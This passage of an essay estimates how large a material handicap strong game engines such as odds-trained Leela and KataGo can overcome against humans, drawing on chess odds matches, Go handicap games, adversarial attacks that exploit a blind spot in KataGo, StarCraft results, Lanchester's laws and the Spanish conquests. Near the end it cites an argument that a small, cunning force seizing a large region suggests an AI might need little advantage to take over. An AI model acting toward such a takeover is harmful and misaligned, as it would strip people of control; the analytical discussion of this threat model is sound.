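The best evidence that familiarity matters comes from games with missing bishops. In tests of contempt with ordinary networks, Leela Chess Zero played reasonably without a rook and a knight but poorly when bishops were missing. A rook and a knight are worth about twice as much as one bishop, so the size of the handicap cannot explain the difference. The developers later wrote that the network "seemed to hallucinate" the missing bishops and neglected the pawn weaknesses left by their absence.

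A bishop begins the game shut in behind its own pawns. In ordinary chess it is rarely captured before those pawns move, so the network had probably seen very few positions in training where the bishop was gone and the pawns had not moved. Removing one bishop also leaves the squares of one colour poorly defended long after the opening. The simulated opponent was weaker than Leela in all these tests, so exploitative play alone was not enough to deal with an unfamiliar position.

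The queen-odds network trained only as White, and a survey of games from March and April 2025 put its break-even rating on Lichess at 2767 as White and 2607 as Black. Unfamiliarity with Black could explain the 160-point difference, but so could White's first move, which is worth more in odds games than in ordinary ones. When the rook-odds bot still used an ordinary network, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gave its expected performance as about 2650 with White and 2500 with Black, a difference almost as large.

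The bot that gives a queen for a knight used a network made for rook odds, yet it beat nearly every master who played it in early 2026. Practice with exactly the right pieces missing was evidently not essential, but it may still help. In the same post, Kaufman says that the bot without two knights does almost as well at a slightly larger handicap because it has a dedicated network.

Search-contempt is the clearest evidence for exploitation, because it gained about 150 points against humans by changing how the engine treats its opponent, without giving the network any new practice. The results with ordinary search also support exploitation. Leela's win rate fell from 35% to 25% with more calculation, which should have helped if unfamiliar positions were the only problem. The drop makes sense if the extra calculation mostly gave the simulated opponent better replies.

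This still leaves most of the improvement to explain. In early 2024, with contempt alone, the developers estimated the queen-odds bot's strength at about 1800 on Lichess in rapid games. By the spring of 2025, after fine-tuning and search-contempt, its break-even rating in blitz averaged about 2690 across the two colours. Part of the difference comes from the faster games, which raised the knight-odds bot's rating by about 200 points. Subtracting that and 150 for search-contempt leaves about 500 points. This estimate is rough because the correction for faster games comes from a different handicap and changes in hardware are ignored.

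The fine-tuned networks probably account for most of those 500 points, but other improvements arrived during the same period. In *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"*, Kaufman credited the bot's progress even in its first 1,500 games to updates to the network, the contempt settings and the book of prepared opening moves.

Fine-tuning also makes the two explanations hard to separate, because every training game both gave the network practice with a piece missing and taught it how a human-like opponent goes wrong. Separating the effects would take at least two new networks, one trained on odds games in which both sides play as well as possible and another trained against human-like opponents with equal material. The developers' accounts do not mention such a comparison. The developers had little reason to run one, since they wanted the strongest bot and could use both kinds of training at once.

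## How large a rating gap each handicap now offsets

The new networks and search soon changed the results against grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches at knight odds. In March 2024 David Navara won six games, lost two and drew two against the contempt version. That December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, won one game, lost six and drew seven against a version with a network trained for odds games.

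Part of each match was played at 3'+2" (three minutes per player plus two seconds per move). Navara scored 75% in those games and Liang 20%. By the Elo formula, Navara performed 191 points above the engine and Liang 241 below it, so the engine seems to have gained about 430 points in nine months. With only six games in one match and ten in the other, the true gain could easily be 200 points more or less.

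A slower match supports the same conclusion. Marcogio9 reports that the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman played 18 unofficial games at knight odds, with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, and won two, drew two and lost 14. He scored 17%, compared with 70% for the grandmasters who played Komodo at the same handicap and time control between 2020 and 2022.

### Elite players in fast games

The best players have done no better in blitz. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, managed only one draw in nine games at knight odds in January 2025, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. By May, players from the world's top fifty had scored 4% in 80 games against the version of Leela then online, without a win.

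*Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) describes the 16 games that Hikaru Nakamura then played under the same conditions. Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, ten of them in a row. His score of 12.5% corresponds to a deficit of 338 rating points. Kaufman thought this slightly exaggerated the difference, because Nakamura wanted a second win and resigned some bad positions early instead of spending several minutes fighting for a draw. If Nakamura had scored one more point in the match, the deficit would have been about 255 rating points.

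*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura, playing with an extra rook at 3'+2", had two wins, five draws and seven losses, a deficit of 130 rating points. The change from a knight to a rook was therefore worth about 210 points to him. Some of that came from having White in eight of the 14 games, since moving first in odds chess is worth about 100 points by Leela Chess Zero's estimate. A faster graphics card helped the bot a little in the second match. Nakamura had expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference.

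He drew a queen-odds match at bullet, in which each player has only a minute or two for the whole game. Other players' bullet games provide much more evidence. Between a November 2024 upgrade and late January 2025, the queen-odds bot played White in 446 one-minute games against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. Kaufman counted 338 wins for the bot, 50 draws and 58 losses. That 81% score implies a rating 256 points above the opponents' average of about 3100, so he put the bot at about 3350, level with the highest-rated human on the site's bullet list. He suggested that a one-minute match against Magnus Carlsen might be fair. Uri Blass, another forum member, doubted that Carlsen was the right opponent, because games that fast also require speed with a mouse.

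In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games against the bot that gives up its queen for a knight. The bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at three minutes per side with no increment, according to Leela Chess Zero, and Kaufman added one second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 further games. Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, had a losing score on the first day but eventually won the prize with a total of 20 to 14. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32, and nobody else scored much above 30%.

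A second challenge opened on 21 March 2026, this time against the bot playing without its two knights and only at 3'+0". To win, a player needed at least ten wins and a winning score overall. Kaufman expected this would probably take someone of Xiong's strength.

### Longer games

Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected to the whole exercise in the forum thread where Kaufman announced the prize (*Queen for Knight challenge*, 2026). Whittington said that silly errors are far too easy to make in blitz and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman accepted that any bot's rating would drop by several hundred points in long games, but replied that titled players seldom agree to long games for small prizes and that more time makes cheating with an engine easier to hide.

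Two earlier events had tested longer games. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion, played eight games against Leela at knight odds, with 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. FIDE, the international chess federation, rated him at 2473. Leela always had White and played without its queen's knight in some games and its king's knight in others. It took a second or two per move. Benjamin won two games, drew five and lost one.

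That score of 4½ to 3½ understates how good his positions were. *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese press report by VnExpress, says that he won the first two games by getting closed positions with symmetrical pawns. In the fourth he had a winning advantage but repeated moves for a draw, and he did the same with extra material in two later games to protect his lead. Leela drew the last game from a lost ending.

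After the first day, the developers raised the search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes per move. Benjamin scored 2½ out of 3 before the change and 2 out of 5 after it. Kaufman acknowledged that this could be a coincidence.

The second event concerned rook odds. In December 2024, Kaufman (2024) said in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* that only strong grandmasters playing rapid games could score about 50% against the rook-odds and knight-odds bots. Blass found it hard to believe that ordinary masters could not beat the rook-odds bot with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and listed 16 accounts that had recently won at least one game against it. Nearly a year later, he organised and helped pay for a test at a chess club in Jerusalem.

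Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 19 players faced the bots on 29 November 2025, with 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. They played for prize money, mostly on real boards at the club, where cheating was much harder than at home. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela played at blitz speed on a single graphics card that ran up to 12 games at once.

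Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 155 points. Its opponents' FIDE ratings averaged 2166, so its performance rating (the rating implied by its results and its opponents' ratings) was 2166 + 155 = 2321. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2220 to 2460. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players' official ratings often lag behind their strength.

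The performance rating also depended on the opponent: it was 2417 against titled players and works out to about 2210 against the others. Kaufman's explanation is that the search treats every opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so Leela often allows early draws by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger players decline. Kaufman put the break-even rating at about 2400, above the average performance rating, so an international master should have roughly even chances with an extra rook in classical chess.

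Humans played very accurately in the games they won. Lichess gives each player an accuracy percentage, which falls as the player's moves worsen the position according to Stockfish. Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, while some players lost with 90% to 92% and some drew with up to 94%. These figures make winning sound harder than it was, because a player who starts with a winning position and goes on to win can't have damaged it badly along the way. High accuracy is therefore partly a result of how the games were selected. The losses are more informative. They mostly came from deep complications that a master can usually work out with enough time, and after one serious error had made the game close, the human generally lost through several smaller errors.

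Seven games at Jerusalem used other handicaps. Leela won both games at knight odds, including one against the top-rated participant, an international master rated 2463. Kaufman took that win as confirming his belief that knight odds in classical chess are fair for a grandmaster rated about 2600. But one game is weak evidence for that figure, and Benjamin, rated more than a hundred points below it, had won his match ten months earlier. The bot had improved since then, but a proper match is still needed to test the figure.

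### What thinking time is worth

In all these games extra time helps almost only the human, because the bot stops at its node limit however much time it has. Kaufman compared the Jerusalem result with 59 games at rook odds, mostly at 3'+2", against grandmasters in the world's top fifty. Their ratings averaged 2714, and Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses, for a performance of 2909. That is 588 points above the 2321 from Jerusalem, a difference he rounded to 600. People are usually estimated to play about 500 points better in classical games than in blitz, so he suggested that odds games widen the difference.

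Kaufman's rule of thumb for Nakamura's match, that tripling a player's time is worth roughly 200 points, fits the larger number. Over 40 moves, 3'+2" gives a player 260 seconds and 90'+30" gives 6,600, about 25 times as much. That is nearly three triplings, or just under 600 points.

But the comparison mixes the effect of thinking time with that of opponent strength. The blitz opponents were more than 500 points stronger than the Jerusalem field, and Leela's performance rises against stronger opponents. If only the titled players at Jerusalem are counted, the difference falls from 588 points to 492, almost exactly the usual estimate. Thinking time is clearly worth several hundred points at rook odds, but the evidence that it's worth more there than in ordinary chess is weak.

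Whittington was right that blitz makes the bot look stronger than it is. But the engine also scores 71% a rook down against players who average 2166 and have more than an hour and a half to think, so time pressure doesn't fully explain its wins.

### Break-even ratings and the pools they belong to

A break-even rating depends heavily on the pool, the group of players whose games against one another produced the ratings. From the same results in the 2026 queen-for-knight games at 3'+1", the Leela Chess Zero project calculated four performance ratings for the bot: 2582 in FIDE blitz, 2614 in FIDE classical, 2860 in Lichess blitz and 3036 in Chess.com blitz. The highest and lowest are 454 points apart, more than the 430 points that the knight-odds bot seems to have gained between Navara's match and Liang's.

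The early 2024 figures in the table are estimates Leela Chess Zero published when the bots still used contempt with ordinary networks. The other figures come from Kaufman's estimates or the performance ratings described above. Leela has White where colour makes a difference.

| Handicap | Time control | Break-even rating | Rating pool | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 5'+5" or slower | about 2800 | Lichess | early 2024 |
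| Knight | 3'+2" to 5'+3" | about 3000 | Lichess | early 2024 |
| Knight | 5'+3" | 3200 | Lichess blitz | March 2025 |
| Knight | 90'+30" | about 2600 | FIDE | December 2025 |
| Rook | rapid | about 2650 | Lichess | early 2024 |
| Rook | 5'+3" | 3050 | Lichess blitz | March 2025 |
| Rook | mostly 3'+2" | 2909 | FIDE | February to December 2025 |
| Rook | 90'+30" | about 2400 | FIDE | December 2025 |
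| Two knights | 90'+30" | 1743, or about 2000 against adults | FIDE | November 2025 |
| Queen for knight | rapid | about 2250 | Lichess | early 2024 |
| Queen for knight | 3'+1" | 2860 | Lichess blitz | March 2026 |
| Queen | rapid | about 1800 | Lichess | early 2024 |
| Queen | 5'+3" | 2550 | Lichess blitz | March 2025 |
| Queen | 1'+0" | about 3350 | Lichess bullet | November 2024 to January 2025 |

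The two-knight row is the least reliable. It comes from five games, three of them against players aged 12 or 13, and a computer crash decided one of the draws. The figure of 2000 for established adults is Kaufman's guess.

Lichess blitz ratings are well above FIDE ratings, and Lichess bullet ratings are higher still, so the 3350 for queen odds does not mean the bot plays better without a queen than without a knight. In bullet games at knight odds, even the early version with contempt won 178 games and drew two against opponents who averaged 2560. The developers could say only that its strength was above 3400 and "off the human scale".

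### Queen odds from 2024 to 2025

The queen-odds bot has changed the most since early 2024, when its developers put it at about 1800 in rapid games. By December 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated its rating at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control. In March 2025, just after search-contempt was introduced, Kaufman estimated it at 2550 at 5'+3" with Leela as White and 2400 as Black.

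The rise from 1800 to 2550 is 750 points, but the first figure is for rapid and the second is for blitz. Allowing about 200 points for the faster games leaves an improvement of around 550 points in just over a year. The survey of games from that March and April put the break-even rating with White at 2767. Two estimates for nearly the same weeks therefore differ by more than 200 points, which gives a fair idea of how uncertain all these numbers are.

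Kaufman reports that a stronger queen-odds network replaced the old one in August 2025, and that a larger one followed in December and gained about 50 points in tests against other bots. He thought that by then a person needed to be close to international master strength to break even with it in blitz. In March 2025, he had recalled that a decade earlier people would have taken the idea of giving ordinary grandmasters queen odds in blitz as a joke.

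### The same queen against two engines

These ratings allow a direct comparison with titotal's games. Scoring 90% against Stockfish with an extra queen made titotal, rated about 1100, equivalent to a player rated 3931 with equal material. The queen therefore seemed to offset

3931 − 1100 = 2831 points.

For the odds-trained engine, Kaufman translated 2550 on Lichess into official titles. A typical international master, rated 2400 by FIDE, should come out ahead at queen odds in blitz, and a typical FIDE Master, rated 2300 and one title lower, should come out behind. Ratings for the best engines with equal material are around 3500 to 3600, and VnExpress puts Leela above 3600. Taking the nearest and farthest pairs, the queen now offsets between

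3500 − 2400 = 1100 points

and

3600 − 2300 = 1300 points.

On these figures, the same piece is worth less than half as much against the odds-trained engine. Some of the difference comes from the rating used for titotal. With titotal's higher Lichess rating of 1600, the figure for Stockfish drops to about 2330. The original figure is also based on only ten games, nine of them wins, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 2500 to 3500.

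The time control also matters, because Kaufman's estimate is for blitz. If going from 5'+3" to a classical time control helps the human by about 500 points, as the rook-odds results suggest, the break-even rating at queen odds falls from about 2350 to 1850, and the queen offsets around 1700 points. This extrapolates from rook odds to queen odds. A difference of about 600 points remains after allowing for both titotal's higher rating and classical time.

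The players also differed in strength, but on Kaufman's sliding scale that should have favoured the master. With an extra queen, a master should be able to offset a much larger rating gap than titotal could. Yet against Leela in blitz, the gap the master can offset is far smaller, most plausibly because of the engine's preparation.

Titotal won nine in ten games against Stockfish with an extra queen, but would have lost nearly every game with the same handicap against the queen-odds bot at 5'+3" in March 2025. The bot's break-even rating was 950 points above titotal's, even with titotal generously rated at 1600. The Elo formula gives an expected score of about 1 in 240 for that gap, though it isn't reliable that far from 50%.

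The engine's rating is the weak point in all of these calculations. Elo ratings measure only differences within a pool, so adding 300 points to every engine on a list would not change the predictions for games between those engines. Only games between engines and people can connect the engine and human scales, and with equal material these games now provide very little information because the person almost always loses. A gap of 1,200 points gives the human an expected score of 1 in 1,000, and a gap of 1,500 gives about 1 in 5,600. It would take thousands of games to distinguish the two gaps.

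Kaufman is fairly sure that the knight-odds network, playing with all its pieces, would beat any human every time, though it might give up a draw over many thousands of games. One draw in 5,000 games would give the human a score of 0.0001, which corresponds to a gap of 1,600 rating points. Adding that gap to Carlsen's rating, which VnExpress gives as 2833, puts the network above 4400, well over the 4000 or so that Kaufman assigns to perfect play. Either his guess is too confident or human and engine ratings don't form one continuous scale across a gap this large.

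However, an error in the engine's rating would not remove the contrast between Stockfish and Leela. If engines should be rated 300 points lower on the human scale, the queen's value drops by 300 points in both calculations, so the difference between them stays the same.

### Who plays the bots online

Most evidence about the bots comes from unsupervised online games. Just over a million had been played by December 2025, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. A sample this large makes random error small but does not reduce bias, and several biases favour the bot.

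*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that people who start winning consistently tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested. Players also tend to move as fast as Leela, even though they have time to think. One commenter on the post said they resigned earlier than usual because the games don't affect anyone's rating and the bot always accepts a rematch. The post's author guessed that such effects inflate the bot's ratings by a couple of hundred points.

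Heavy users can also distort the results. At the largest handicap, one person rated between 1400 and 1499 played more than a thousand games and produced a spike in the data. In Kaufman's thread on the million games, a regular queen-odds player wrote that he had played about 1,400 games and won nearly 20% of them, many at time controls he no longer plays.

The humans' ratings can be badly wrong too. Lichess starts new accounts at 1500, and several winners on Blass's December 2024 list had exactly that provisional rating. One of those accounts, turton, later appeared on a queen-odds leaderboard with an estimated strength of 2597. Rating such a player at 1500 makes the bot look far weaker than it is. Undetected engine use by the human has the same effect.

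Practice against the bot also improves a player's results. One commenter, with a Lichess blitz rating around 2470, lost the first few games at queen odds and needed about 70 games at 5'+3" to reach a score above 50%. Xiong also lost on his first day and credited his eventual win partly to earlier bullet games against the queen-odds bot. A break-even rating therefore describes a typical mix of opponents, and a lower-rated player who studies the bot can beat it.

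The bot also did well in the supervised games at Jerusalem, which avoid most of these problems, so bias is unlikely to explain the main result. The online figures could still easily be off by 100 or 200 points.

### Handicaps larger than a queen

At queen odds, the best players win more often than they lose against Leela once they have two minutes on the clock instead of one, or an extra second per move. Kaufman, who is 78, says that he usually loses to the queen-odds bot in blitz and usually beats it in rapid. He adds that the human generally has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose at queen odds, but can lose through a series of small errors at smaller handicaps.

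For weaker players, the developers offer handicaps well beyond a queen. LeelaPieceOdds can start without its bishops and knights, without its queen and a rook, or, at the extreme, without its queen and both rooks. This last handicap leaves Leela with 20 points of material against 39 on the beginner's scale.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimated in December 2024 that each point of material changes the bot's performance by roughly 70 rating points, counting a queen as 9 points, a rook as 4.6 and a knight as 3. Kaufman's figures from March 2025 imply a larger effect. His break-even rating fell by 650 points between knight odds and queen odds, a difference of 6 points of material, or about 108 rating points per point of material.

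These figures allow a rough estimate for the largest handicap, which removes both rooks as well as the queen. It adds 9.2 points of material to queen odds, which should lower the break-even rating at 5'+3" from 2550 to between 1550 and 1900 on Lichess. A player who broke even at queen odds would then score about 98% or more. The calculation assumes that each further piece weakens the bot by the same amount. That kind of assumption failed for ordinary engines, so the estimate is reliable only in predicting that the break-even rating would fall, not by how much.

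A large enough handicap can let even a near-beginner beat Leela. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in their life, gave up on queen odds after several losses and tried odds of two bishops and two knights. It took them nine games, including one stalemate, and about 40 minutes to win. Leela started with only a queen, two rooks and pawns, so it ran short of pieces once the commenter had forced an exchange or two. In the ending it had so few moves that the commenter could check each one for danger before replying. The original poster agreed that the game is usually over once Leela is down to a couple of pieces, although it had still forced a stalemate a few times when its opponent got lazy.

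## Skill against numbers in Go, strategy games and war

Captured chess pieces never come back, so a player with a large enough lead can keep trading pieces until even Leela has nothing left to attack with. Many other contests don't work this way, and skill may make up for more or less material in them than in chess. The best measurements outside chess come from Go. There are very few for computer strategy games, and the evidence from war spans centuries but doesn't come from controlled experiments.

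### Handicap stones

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two to nine stones already on the board. This gives the weaker player extra material without taking any from the stronger player.

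In the usual amateur ranking system, one rank is supposed to equal one handicap stone, so a player four ranks below the opponent takes four stones. The handicap is worth half a stone less than its nominal number because White makes the next move. Nordic Go Dojo's *Table* values a full stone at 13 points of territory, so a two-stone handicap, which is worth one and a half stones, comes to 19.5 points.

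KataGo, a free program by the computer scientist David Wu, is the usual benchmark for machine strength. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of titotal's essay said that KataGo on consumer hardware could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. Wu replied that two stones was more accurate for the very best professionals at tournament time limits, and that three or four might suit weaker professionals or extremely fast games. Earlier games are inconclusive. The forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* mentions a series in which Yoonyoung lost every game to KataGo, mostly with a three-stone handicap, and a game that Choi Cheolhan won with two stones.

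Firmer evidence came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones against KataGo in a three-game match. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. The conditions favoured him. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

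Few people had expected Shin to win. 류 (2026) reports in *인간 신진서, 최강 바둑 AI 깼다* that KataGo had beaten professionals in many practice games with a two-stone handicap, and that some had lost even with four stones. Shin says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* that he at first lost every two-stone practice game against a program of similar strength, and began to win only as he prepared for the match.

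Two wins in three games are compatible with a true winning chance from 9% to 99%, and Shin said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently at this handicap. The match still makes Wu's estimate of two stones seem more accurate than the commenter's three or four, at least for one exceptionally well-prepared player with plenty of time.

The broadcast showed Shin starting with a 99% chance of winning and a lead of 18.5 points. That estimate assumes the two players are equally strong. By the Elo formula, a 99% chance equals a rating gap of about 800 points. If Shin and KataGo were about even with the two-stone handicap, the stones offset a gap of roughly that size. The figure is only good for a rough comparison, since a starting chance of 99.5% would raise it to 920. Still, it is of the same order as the 1,150 points that a missing knight seemed to offset when grandmasters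 played Komodo.

Shin also won much as titotal beat Stockfish, but by settling parts of the board so that nothing more happened there, since stones can't be exchanged. In the second game he followed a memorised opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which left a quarter of the board settled, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the first game went wrong after KataGo played an unfamiliar move early on and Shin later miscalculated in a corner. Shin said it had been very hard to give up his own style and play purely defensively, according to 류 (2026) in *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’*.

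### Training with unequal search budgets

Shin thought the weakness of his opponent, KataGo, was being "too perfect", because it did not take desperate risks even when it was behind. This resembles lc's complaint about Stockfish. KataGo has had some training for handicap games, but none against people.

Wu, posting as lightvector, explained the method in *KataGo new run* in January 2020. KataGo learns by playing against itself. In a small share of the training games, one side searches much more than the other, up to eight times as much, but starts behind. An extra input to the neural network indicates which side it is playing for. The side with more search learns to favor complicated positions, where its opponent is more likely to make mistakes, while the side with less search learns to play solidly and keep things simple.

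White now looks for positions that would be good if a strong player and a weaker one played out the rest of the game, though neither side makes mistakes on purpose. In a real handicap match, nobody has to reduce the search for either side, because the network has already learned to judge positions this way. After the training, KataGo stopped opening high-handicap games by invading all four corners at once, perhaps because those invasions settle the corners too early.

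One network plays both sides in training, so the weaker side soon learns to counter any trick that works too well. The training therefore favours general ways of using an advantage in calculation over particular traps. It also never teaches KataGo which mistakes are peculiar to humans. Wu later called the effect of the training fairly minor, and he was fairly confident that top amateurs and professionals would do better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker players. He wrote that anyone who wanted a strong handicap program for use against people should begin by modelling human play, as Leela's developers later did for chess. KataGo is more specialised for handicap play than Stockfish but less so than the odds-trained Leela, so Shin's two stones may not be enough against a Go program built as carefully for that purpose as Leela was.

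A test in Seoul in April 2026 may have involved such a program. Code Name: BlueSpot Operations' *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026) announced seven games between GreenSpot, a program aimed at handicap play, and professionals ranked roughly 313th to 446th in the world. The program ran on a single graphics card. Each player had five minutes plus three 30-second periods, and the handicap rose or fell by one stone after each game.

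*Code Name* (xela, 2026) reports that the professionals won both games at six stones, one of three at five and the only game at four, and lost the only game at three by running out of time. That puts the break-even handicap near five stones. Players who discussed the games in *Anyone else looking forward to this?* noticed a lot of trick moves, which suggests exploitative play. But they also thought the professionals had played badly in their losses at five stones, and one suspected a technical fault in the game lost on time. The professionals were weaker than Shin and had far less thinking time, so the program's design can't account for all of the three extra stones. The organisers have announced another series against top professionals, which would be a fairer comparison.

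### Winning without extra stones

A weaker player can also beat a superhuman Go program without a handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

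Their attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually predicts victory with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs.

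People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned it from the attacker's games and won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine stones. If each stone is worth 13 points, and half a stone is subtracted because White moves next, he began about 110 points behind. A human professional with nine stones would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine had less general skill than the bot and less material, and he won because he knew about one specific defect.

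KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original attacker soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47% of games against the retrained network.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness more thoroughly:

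- They tested KataGo's own repairs as they stood in May 2024, after much more training on such positions. A new attacker won 56% of games, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.
- They alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, beat the final defender 81% of the time at a lower search setting.
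- They replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, a different design. Attacks on ring-shaped groups beat that as well.

These results show that a system can be very strong on average and still have a weakness that a beginner could learn to avoid. They also suggest that a weaker side may find it hard to discover such a weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the defect before their program found it. The program needed a very large number of games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses or refuse to play.

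### Strategy games with unequal resources

Several readers of titotal's essay wanted the same experiment in a real-time strategy game such as StarCraft. Players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns, and each sees only the map near their own units. No careful experiment seems to have measured how much skill a given shortage of resources offsets in such a game, the way the odds matches have for chess.

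The closest results come from research with other aims. *TStarBots*, a 2018 paper by Sun and colleagues at Tencent, reported programs that beat StarCraft II's strongest built-in opponents, some of which cheat by seeing the whole map and gathering resources faster. Skill overcame a material disadvantage, but the losers were scripted programs with habits a learning program could exploit, and the researchers did not vary the handicap to find the level at which the two sides were evenly matched.

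DeepMind's AlphaStar gives some evidence about a different handicap, limited information. It beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by five games to none while able to see all the visible parts of the map at once. A later version had to move a camera as people do, and Komincz beat it in an exhibition game in January 2019. He repeatedly threatened its base with a small force, and AlphaStar kept pulling its larger army back to defend. This was one game against a version with less training, so the camera may not explain the loss. *Handicapping competitive games* suggests using similar restrictions as handicaps in Go, such as hiding the colours of the stones from the stronger player. A series of games with such restrictions could show how much information is worth compared with material.

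### Lanchester's square law

For war, the best-known formula is that of the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it during the First World War. Suppose that army A has A soldiers who each put enemy soldiers out of action at a rate α, and that army B has B soldiers who do so at a rate β. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, the losses are

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Both αA² and βB² then shrink at the same rate, 2αβAB, so the difference between them stays constant. The army with the larger value wins if both fight to the end, so an army's strength is its effectiveness per soldier multiplied by the square of its numbers.

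Take 1,000 soldiers against 3,000. For an even fight,

β × 1,000² = α × 3,000²,

so β must be nine times α. If the soldiers are equally effective, the larger army wins with √(3,000² − 1,000²), or about 2,828, still standing. It wipes out the 1,000 and loses only 172.

The smaller army needs less of an advantage in effectiveness if it can fight its enemies one group at a time. Against three separate groups of 1,000, it needs to overcome 3 × 1,000² instead of 3,000², so three times the effectiveness is enough. Lanchester applied this reasoning to Nelson's plan for Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46. In a general engagement, the squares are 1,600 and 2,116, and the British lose. Nelson intended to attack half the enemy line with 32 ships while 8 held off the rest. The British total becomes 32² + 8² = 1,088 and the enemy's 23² + 23² = 1,058, which gives the British a slight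 advantage even with equal gunnery.

Lanchester had a second law for hand-to-hand fighting, where only a few soldiers can reach each other at a time. In this law, a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, rather than times the square of its numbers, so a side outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness to match its opponent.

Real battles have not followed the square law closely. J. H. Engel, in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), fitted it well to American numbers at Iwo Jima, but he had no daily figures for Japanese losses, so the data only loosely constrained the fit. Willard, in *Lanchester as Force in History* (1962), examined about 1,500 land battles between 1618 and 1905 and did not find the pattern the square law predicts. Lucas and Turkes (2004) had daily data from both sides for the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and found that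 none of the standard Lanchester laws fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others.

This is unsurprising, since armies take cover, hold troops in reserve and retreat long before they are wiped out. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how an army uses its forces, especially cover, dispersal and coordination, explains modern battles better than numbers or technology do. The factor of nine illustrates how steeply the required skill can rise with numbers, but it is not suited to predicting a war.

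### The Spanish conquests

Some small forces have won against far worse odds than three to one. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discussed several in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a few thousand men at most. Kokotajlo concludes that a small group with somewhat better technology and more cunning can sometimes take over a large region quickly, even if it starts with hardly any of the region's resources and knows little about it. If so, an AI might need less of an advantage than people suppose.

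Historians object first that the head count omits the Spaniards' allies. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs fought in the final siege of Tenochtitlan. If there were 900 Spaniards and 100,000 allies, which is within the usual range of estimates, the Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attacking force. They had lost hundreds of men fighting their way out of the city in 1520, before they assembled that coalition. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered supplied him with troops.

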